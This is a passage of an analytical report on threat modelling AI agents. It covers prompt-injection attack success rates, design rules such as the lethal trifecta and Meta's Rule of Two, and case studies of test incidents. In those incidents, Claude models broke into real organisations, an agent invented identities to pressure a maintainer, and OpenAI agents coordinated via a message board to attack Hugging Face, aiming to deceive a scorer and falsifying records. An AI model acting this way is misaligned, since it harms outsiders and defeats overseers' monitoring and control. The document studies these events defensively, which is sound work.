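Figures can be compared only within a column, because each setting had its own scenarios, attacks and number of attempts. Opus 5's figures of 3.70% in the browser and 0.54% on the desktop are therefore not evidence that browsers are seven times as dangerous.

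The models' ranking can be compared across settings, though, and it changes. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 let through almost three times as many attacks as Mythos 5 on the desktop, but Mythos 5 let through about thirty times as many as Sonnet 5 in the browser. Anthropic does not explain the reversal, and part of it may come from which models the testers had in mind when they prepared their attacks. The effect of extended thinking also varied by setting. For Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it lowered the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

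The share of attempts that succeed can also make a model look safer than it is. Without safeguards, only 0.56% of the coding attacks on Opus 5 worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and risk discovery if they keep trying. That argument is reasonable for a coding agent in a closed container but weaker for an agent that answers a public mailbox, where anyone can write again and learn from the reply.

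Repeated attempts made attacks more likely to succeed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to results VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. On a desktop, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment without safeguards, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The two settings probably had separate tests, as they did for Opus 5, so the size of the gap means little, although VentureBeat describes the results as the same attack moved from one system to another.

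In the desktop setting without safeguards, if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts, because 1 − 0.822⁸ is roughly 79%. It took 200 attempts, which suggests that the attack succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and never in others. The details of a scenario therefore matter as well as the setting, and an average over 14 or 40 scenarios may be a poor guide to the one that resembles the dental practice.

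### Two rules for shrinking the surface

Few organisations can run such tests, so some practitioners recommend avoiding dangerous combinations of properties from the start. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that lead such an agent to find the private data and send it to the attacker.

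A single tool may supply the whole combination. Willison's example is a tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes where those strangers could see them. In the many cases he collected, suppliers usually fixed the problem by blocking the route through which data could leave, which removes a column from the grid. Someone who combines tools from several suppliers has no supplier to do this for them. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

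Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes something or communicates externally

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties in a single session should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as sending messages. For example, a hidden instruction to wipe the practice's calendar would steal nothing, so Meta's rule covers it but the trifecta doesn't.

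Meta describes three agents, each of which gives up a different property. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask before it books or pays, and it may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. A research assistant can read and contact any site, but it uses a browser with no logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent works on live company systems but reads only material whose authorship the company has checked. The dental practice's coding agent also fits the rule. It reads outside text and may see confidential code, but nothing it does leaves the container until the developer approves it.

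The practice's browser agent has all three properties. For supplier research, it could work in a fresh browser without logins. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration mid-session. For example, it could search the internet, then lose external communication before it opens internal systems. The order is essential because the agent may already have read a hostile instruction during the search. Cutting off communication would prevent a leak, but under Meta's definition of [C], the agent should also lose the ability to change internal records.

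Neither rule covers everything. Meta excludes the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and the spread of spam, among other things. The research assistant could satisfy the rule and still fill in a stranger's form with rubbish. The approval step can also fail, as in Meta's example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

A more practical objection is that useful agents often need all three properties. *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* argues that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta restricts. The private data and untrusted inputs it lists, such as customer records, invoices, customers' emails and suppliers' documents, are common in ordinary offices. An agent that reschedules dental appointments has to read patients' messages, check the calendar and send replies. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some sought-after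 uses, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

The properties come in degrees, however, which weakens the objection. The appointment agent could be limited to seeing free slots and the sender's own booking, with no access to treatment records, and to replying only to the sender's address. It would still have all three properties, but a successful injection would give attackers little they did not already have. The company behind the agent software Browser Use recommended limits of this kind when researchers reported weaknesses to it. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), the company acknowledged that protection needs several layers, such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited privileges. The limited appointment agent would still break the letter of Meta's rule, so the practice should be able to explain why each remaining pair in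 the grid is tolerable.

### The setting and loss of control

Work on much graver outcomes takes the same approach. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anybody's control and people have no clear way to regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, starts from the premise that it is hard to know which capabilities and tendencies would lead to that outcome. Policymakers cannot yet base rules on them, so the Playbook directs policymakers to deployment context, affordances and permissions, which they can act on today.

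A system's deployment context is what it is for and where it works. Affordances are what its surroundings make possible, and permissions are what somebody has authorised it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives running code, starting financial transactions and opening online accounts as examples of actions that need permission. Affordances and permissions differ in Anthropic's example of the calendar invitation, where the agent wasn't permitted to use email but could still write to people through the calendar.

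Affordances and permissions together determine how many columns the grid has, but the importance of each column depends on the deployment context. The route count doesn't reflect that context. The desktop agent at a dental practice may have 48 routes and still be unable to cause a catastrophe, while an agent in a power station's control room might have two and deserve far more attention. The International AI Safety Report also holds that the likelihood and severity of losing control both depend heavily on where and how people deploy a system. It warns that competition may push companies to weaken limits on deployment when those limits are costly.

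The Playbook claims to "largely" sidestep the uncertainties about capabilities and tendencies. The qualification is necessary because a capable agent can discover affordances that nobody listed, and the analyst cannot describe these without some idea of what the model can do. The Playbook recommends reassessing every restriction at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, which helps if a new model is treated as such a change.

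### Does a more robust model matter more?

Some evidence favours putting the model first. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan results in which attackers had 15 attempts at each model. They compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. With a gap that large, a threat model should distinguish between the two whatever container they run in.

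Models also differ in how they behave when there is no attacker. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of these scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

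Developers are trying to lower these rates further. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its models before release. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If a model hardly ever obeys hostile text, the number of rows in the grid matters much less.

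But Opus 5 reached zero only with auto mode. Without it, the model let through 3.70% of attempts, while the older Opus 4.8 with auto mode let through just one in 1,290. Most of the protection therefore comes from auto mode, a safeguard in the harness, which is part of the setting. A company that ran Opus 5 in its own harness would not automatically have that safeguard.

A test with no successful attacks also does not show that attacks cannot succeed. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials) would allow a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, and attackers do not choose at random. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, recounts that a commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code found no successful attacks, but an independent researcher later succeeded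 in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

Whether the model or its safeguards contribute more to security seems to vary between settings. In browser tests from 2025 with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found an attack success rate of 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards, 10.7% with the original safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. Opus 4.5, the most robust model, had a rate of 8.0% without safeguards, so the weaker model with improved safeguards did better than the stronger model without any. The 2026 browser results follow the same pattern. In coding and on the desktop, however, Opus 5 alone did better than Opus 4.8 with probes, possibly because probes check only what comes in, while auto mode also checks what the agent is about to do.

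*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues, from experience of running a browser agent, that safety requires "better architectural decisions instead of better LLMs". The paper appeared before the latest gains in robustness, and "instead of" now looks too strong. The more modest claim in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), that careful training may not be enough to secure a deployment with broad permissions, fits the evidence better.

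Narrow permissions also limit harms that begin with the agent. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model had used a command-line tool to open a website after the permitted tool failed, although its instructions prohibited this. An earlier version guessed passwords after a test accidentally logged it out of a service. Attempts to get round restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but no hostile text caused them, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them. Narrow permissions also stay in place when the supplier replaces the model.

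## Anthropic's test incidents: when the description of the environment was wrong

An analyst can count an agent's routes to harm only if they know what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, wrongly thought were cut off from the internet.

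The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides secret information, the "flag", on another machine and tells the model to break in and retrieve it by any method. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the machines were online. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

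### The review and its correction

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the company Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them had led to a break-in, four at the same organisation. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, as the US congressman Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive.

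These figures were too low. The review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that has agreed to investigate the incidents. They included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) therefore counts four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

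Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A tester who watched a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong, but a company that runs its tests this many times should expect rare events. A threat model for such tests should therefore estimate the likelihood of a break-in over the whole programme as well as in a single run.

### How the models reached real systems

The four runs against one organisation all used Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional company the same name as a real website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company, downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

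Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because a document in the exercise had mentioned a package with the same name. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already run it. One system belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.

An internal research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target online, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

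In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by changing a network address. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In three of the four incidents, the model went outside the exercise after it failed to solve the task or lost its target. The network fault made the break-ins possible, and the broken or very difficult tasks probably made them more likely.

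### How much the false description explains

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that assessment in September and now thinks it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that it acted recklessly.

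Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with altered information. Adding stronger signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated alternative.

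For Opus 4.7, being told that access was forbidden mattered more than evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays and in 67% when Anthropic added such evidence. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The replays start in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that an agent needs to know what it is allowed to do as well as what is real.

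Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's account. Casar complained that Anthropic was withholding the logs needed to test its claims. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but in July it said it could not yet release the others without exposing the affected organisations. Irregular has added little publicly, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its short statement praising Anthropic's transparency.

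### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added more layers. A new classifier monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

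Anthropic has also asked outside testers to commit to new practices if they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, their tests should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and they should verify that isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the challenge is solvable and monitor each run as it happens.

Prompts should now state which targets and actions are in scope, and they should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured and the agent can reach the internet, whereas the description would mislead the agent. An agent may still disregard the instruction. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope into the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder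 came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, in October Anthropic reported more unintended contact with real websites and suspended internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

### When the testers knew the internet was on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 that involved no misunderstanding about the network. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access, partly so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol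 took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because AISI also counted failed attempts and used a different challenge.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

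AISI knew its network settings but misjudged what the agents would do with them. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This error doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

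Better information might not have been enough. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after it was told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, the model started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. An analyst can use a correct description of the environment to identify what an agent could damage, but the likelihood of that damage still depends on the model.

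AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and on the 28th AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI is now adding that, along with tighter network controls, and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

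### What to describe, and how to check it

The Anthropic and AISI cases indicate that each entry in a description of an agent's operating environment should include how and when somebody checked it, because "no internet access" was a plausible entry that nobody had tested.

Network reach means every system the agent can connect to, directly or through another machine. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the task, and the other two got online through machines in the exercise. A test from the starting machine alone might have caught only the direct connection, so the tester should attempt outside connections from every machine the agent could come to control. Anthropic also recommends having the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a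 second sandbox.

The list of identities and credentials should include those the agent could find as well as those it is given. Mythos 5 got onto the internet with a credential it found, and Opus 4.6 became an administrator on an outsider's machine after reading a password in a file. Someone can check this entry by searching the environment for stored passwords and keys, logging in with each one and recording what it opens. At the dental practice, this might reveal that the password for the appointment calendar also opens the treatment records.

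The analyst has to consider data beyond what the team put into the environment. Anthropic's exercises contained only invented material, and the company concedes that such a setup may appear low-risk, but the real data was in other people's systems. The most direct check is to search from the agent's own account for something the agent should not be able to find, such as a patient's record, instead of relying on a list of permissions.

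Outside parties are the people and organisations that the agent could affect, even if they have no connection with the task. They include the real company that happened to share a name with the one Irregular invented, and the maintainers of the software project in AISI's case. Before a test, someone can look up every invented company, web address and software package in public registers to check that no real one exists and that nobody could unexpectedly create one. The description should also record how to contact the outside parties the team can foresee.

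Other agents belong in the description of the environment, even if each agent is supposed to work alone. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A simple check is to have one agent write a harmless marker everywhere it can and see whether a second agent can read it.

Leaving the same marker in place after the first run also shows what persists between runs. Opus 4.7 found traces in the real company's system, including a user called "ctf@example.com", that Anthropic suspects came from other AI instances. The analyst also needs to know what does not persist. The research model's target lasted only 24 hours, while the runs in the four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Keeping the environment running for as long as the longest expected run would have exposed the mismatch.

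Finally, the description needs to name the person or team responsible for operating each part. Anthropic wrote the prompt and ran the harness, Irregular built the environment, and each apparently assumed something different about the network. In his letter, Casar asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. Both sides can check the arrangement by approving one written list of settings and then rehearsing a failure together. One person triggers an alert, and the others check who receives it and whether the command to stop the agent works. Such a rehearsal would probably have revealed the broken command in the January incident.

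### Does the description come first?

Threat modelling should begin with the description, because without it the analyst cannot judge the possible harms or their likelihood. Schneider (2007), in *Schneider on Security*, says that the threats to a system are not easy to identify, but that knowing what services it provides and what data it stores gives some insight. Anthropic's tests show how a single wrong entry can change a MATRA score. An outsider suffers a break-in only if the agent attacks what it finds and a real system is within reach. The task makes the attack highly likely. If the analyst believes the machines are offline, the likelihood of reaching a real system is Low, and with High impact the score is 3. If the machines are online and the analyst rates that likelihood High, the score is 9. An analyst who trusted the description, though, would probably not have listed the scenario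 at all.

A correct description can also become wrong. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, counts changes in the environment among the common causes of failure in security protocols, the rules by which machines identify one another and exchange messages. In the early 1980s, organisations such as IBM and Visa set standards for bank cards that assumed the data on the magnetic strip was not secret and card equipment would be only in trustworthy places, such as banks. The standards therefore required encryption only for the PIN. Both assumptions became false when banks later put security codes on the strip to stop forgeries and extended card payments to all kinds of shops. In 1993, Dutch customers complained of withdrawals they had not made, and the banks insisted that their systems were secure. The withdrawals were traced to an employee at a filling station near Utrecht who had tapped the line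 from the card reader and watched customers enter their PINs. The changes had been so gradual that the industry did not foresee the problem.

AISI's error resembles the banks' because its decision to allow internet access had been more defensible with weaker models. Anthropic's description, by contrast, was already wrong when the affected runs began. A connection test before each run would catch Anthropic's mistake but not AISI's, since AISI's network was working as intended. Catching AISI's mistake requires a revision trigger, meaning a change or finding that requires the team to revisit the threat model. The arrival of a more capable model should have been a trigger for AISI.

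PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis), a method developed by Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana, sets out the business's objectives and security requirements in the first of its seven stages, before describing the technology in the next two. The argument for this order is that analysts need to know which losses matter before they can decide which details to leave out. A full description of an agent's environment would include its machine, the network, every service on that network and, if the agent has internet access, most of the world's computers.

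Anderson also gives an example that favours PASTA. In the Second World War, Allied aircraft carried transmitters that answered a radar signal to identify the aircraft as friendly. By January 1944 the Allies had learned that the Germans were triggering these transmitters to track bombers at twice the normal radar range. Designers who were thinking only about fire from their own side needed to add enemy tracking to their list of outcomes, and a more detailed description of the transmitter would not have helped them.

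But an organisation that starts from its own business objectives may easily overlook people it has no dealings with. Anthropic sensibly protected itself by running its tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, but the tests still harmed outsiders.

A compromise is to start with a short list of critical objectives, which are outcomes so grave that the threat model must cover them, whether an attacker seeks them or the agent causes them. For a capture-the-flag test, the list might include a break-in at an outside organisation, an attempt to deceive a real person, and an agent that nobody can stop. The analyst then describes the environment along the routes to each outcome, stopping at any barrier that testing has shown to hold. The analyst can leave out the internet if every attempt to connect to the outside fails, but if one succeeds, the analyst must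 either close that connection or describe who the agent could reach through it.

This approach settles most of the dispute, since the list limits what the team has to describe and the description shows which outcomes are possible. Its main weakness is that people write the list before they know the environment well. AISI had not anticipated that agents would use the internet against real people, so it might have left deception off its first list. Naming the maintainers of public software projects as outside parties in the description could have led AISI to add it. The team should revisit the list once the description is complete.

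A description of the environment guided only by a list of grave outcomes will still miss some lesser harms. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police site marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. Few teams would list a false web form submission as a grave outcome, so their description might never mention web forms. A team that accepts this gap should record such harms as outside its scope, so that the next person to give the agent a browser knows that nobody has examined them.

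## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: when separate agents shared an environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. As in Anthropic's tests, the agents were doing a cybersecurity exercise and nobody had told them to attack an outsider. But at OpenAI, hundreds of agents carried out the attack together, although each was supposed to work alone. Even an accurate description of one agent and its sandbox would not have revealed the danger of agents acting together.

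### The threat model behind the tests

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the test and the risks its safeguards addressed, which is enough to reconstruct the threat model. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires the agent to turn a particular flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. It also ran the models without the system prompts and automatic review it uses in its products.

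Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents often need packages (ready-made software components). The containers could not download these from the internet, so they fetched them through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI says it designed the network controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, block prohibited destinations and make it easier to see what a model did on the network.

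This design is reasonable if four things are true:

- one run cannot affect another
- the package service supplies packages and does nothing else
- an agent that cannot solve its task simply fails
- staff will notice serious misbehaviour and stop it in time

Under those assumptions, switching off the refusals costs little, because the agent can damage only a container that OpenAI will discard anyway.

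OpenAI had already considered that an agent could itself be a threat. On 1 July, its engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to take over a system "in an overzealous fashion" while trying to help, according to the technology news site The Stack. He recommended putting each sandbox in a small virtual machine, which is harder to escape than a container. His talk dealt mainly with the sandbox boundary, but the agents reached the internet through the package service.

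### How the assumptions failed

The trouble began in training on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get to them through the package service, failed, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the service, so they could leave and read such notes without breaking into anything. Other agents found the notes and replied, and the service became a message board. The agents communicated with each other and reached the internet even though OpenAI had enabled neither in many of these training environments.

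By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. An internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access around then. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

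The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken the service over. It rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaw, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again, through the same service but by a different route.

The rebuild had erased the old notes, but the internal research model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board. Its agents soon started a new one. Emptying the shared storage was therefore not a full reset, because the model had carried over a habit from earlier runs.

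Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for other routes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they had longer to work. An agent with an unsolvable task and a large budget keeps searching, and each attempt is another chance to find a way out.

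Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production infrastructure by using logins accidentally exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They obtained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert about its internal systems. OpenAI's monitoring had produced alerts in June and early July, but none led staff to stop the tests permanently.

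### What the agents were looking for

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides most of the detail about the agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym experiments from 7 July. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

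METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, although OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The agents already had a way to produce answers. They developed a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records that would show them how to deceive the scorer.

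The agents attacked a company to get round this check, which OpenAI did not have in place. As far as METR could tell, they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. The agents formed their wrong description of the environment themselves, from a public paper, whereas Anthropic's incidents began with a wrong description given to the models.

The evidence on motive is less clear-cut than METR's headline finding. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When limited to one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely. For the analysis, it also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken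 part in the attack, and it acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberately misleading results. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in scope and could redact non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any redaction that was important to its conclusions.

The agents' motive affects which assets belong in the threat model. An analyst who expects agents to steal answers will secure the answer keys. That would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents were looking for anything that might reveal how the scorer worked, and some had only a vague hope of finding something useful. The scorer is also an asset, and so are the transcripts, which responders rely on to learn what an agent has done. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases it found were small experiments.

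### From one run to a group of runs

A data flow diagram of a single ExploitGym run shows an agent, a container and a package service. If a second run is added, the diagram also shows that the service can carry messages between agents, because one arrow goes from the first agent to the service and another goes from the service to the second agent. Drawing both agents in one diagram would reveal a similar channel at the dental practice, where an email agent and a coding agent might save their notes in the same folder. A hostile instruction that the email agent copies from an email could then reach the coding agent, which never reads email.

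Shared storage also let the agents pool their discoveries. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. A second agent confirmed the weakness and told the others, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join the attack. That afternoon, a third agent gained deeper access. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses, logins and permissions into attack routes that are hard to see when an analyst assesses each weakness separately.

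The agents also cooperated in ways that a threat model of a single run would leave out. Some coordinated the work and gave others assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the group information. An analyst who assumes that every agent pursues its own score would dismiss such an experiment as pointless. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

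The agents did little to restrain one another. One agent dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset after another objected that this would be social engineering. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that tried to alert a person. Having agents with the same training check one another is therefore a poor substitute for independent checks.

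It is better to analyse together all the runs that can influence one another through storage, logins, a network or training, even if they happen at different times. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access.

To model a group this large, the analyst can list the things that more than one run can change or read, instead of examining all 719,400 pairs that 1,200 agents form. At OpenAI, a single service near the top of that list would have accounted for most of the communication. METR also found agents exchanging files through outside websites, so the analyst has to extend the list if an agent gets out of its environment.

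### How a 1% chance becomes near certainty

Suppose that each run has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of *n* runs miss it is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one agent makes the discovery is about 10% for 10 runs, 63% for 100 runs and 99.9994% for 1,200 runs. Even with 1,200 runs, only about 12 agents would make it, and each could use it only in its own run.

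Now suppose that the first agent to find the flaw posts it where all the others can read it. The chance that at least one agent finds it is still 99.9994%, but the number of agents that can use it rises from about 12 to 1,200. For any particular agent, the chance of being able to use the flaw rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

Sharing makes an even greater difference when an attack needs several flaws, each with a 1% chance of discovery per run:

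| Flaws needed | Chance in one run | At least one success in 1,200 separate runs | 1,200 runs that share discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.9994% | 99.9994% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 11% | 99.999% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.12% | 99.998% |

If agents can't share what they find, a single agent has to find every flaw itself. Its chance of finding two flaws is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds both is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11%. If the agents share their findings, different agents can find different flaws. The chance that at least one agent finds a given flaw is 0.999994, so the chance that the group finds both is 0.999994², or about 99.999%. With three layers of defence, 1,200 separate agents would almost never get through, but the same agents with a message board almost always would.

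The figures are invented. The calculation assumes that agents can look for each flaw without having found the others, and that the runs last long enough for them to use what they learn. It also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful because copies of one model in identical containers may all miss the same flaw. The formula applies only if the 1% is the chance that one run finds a flaw that exists. If it is the chance that any usable flaw exists, running 1,200 agents does not increase it.

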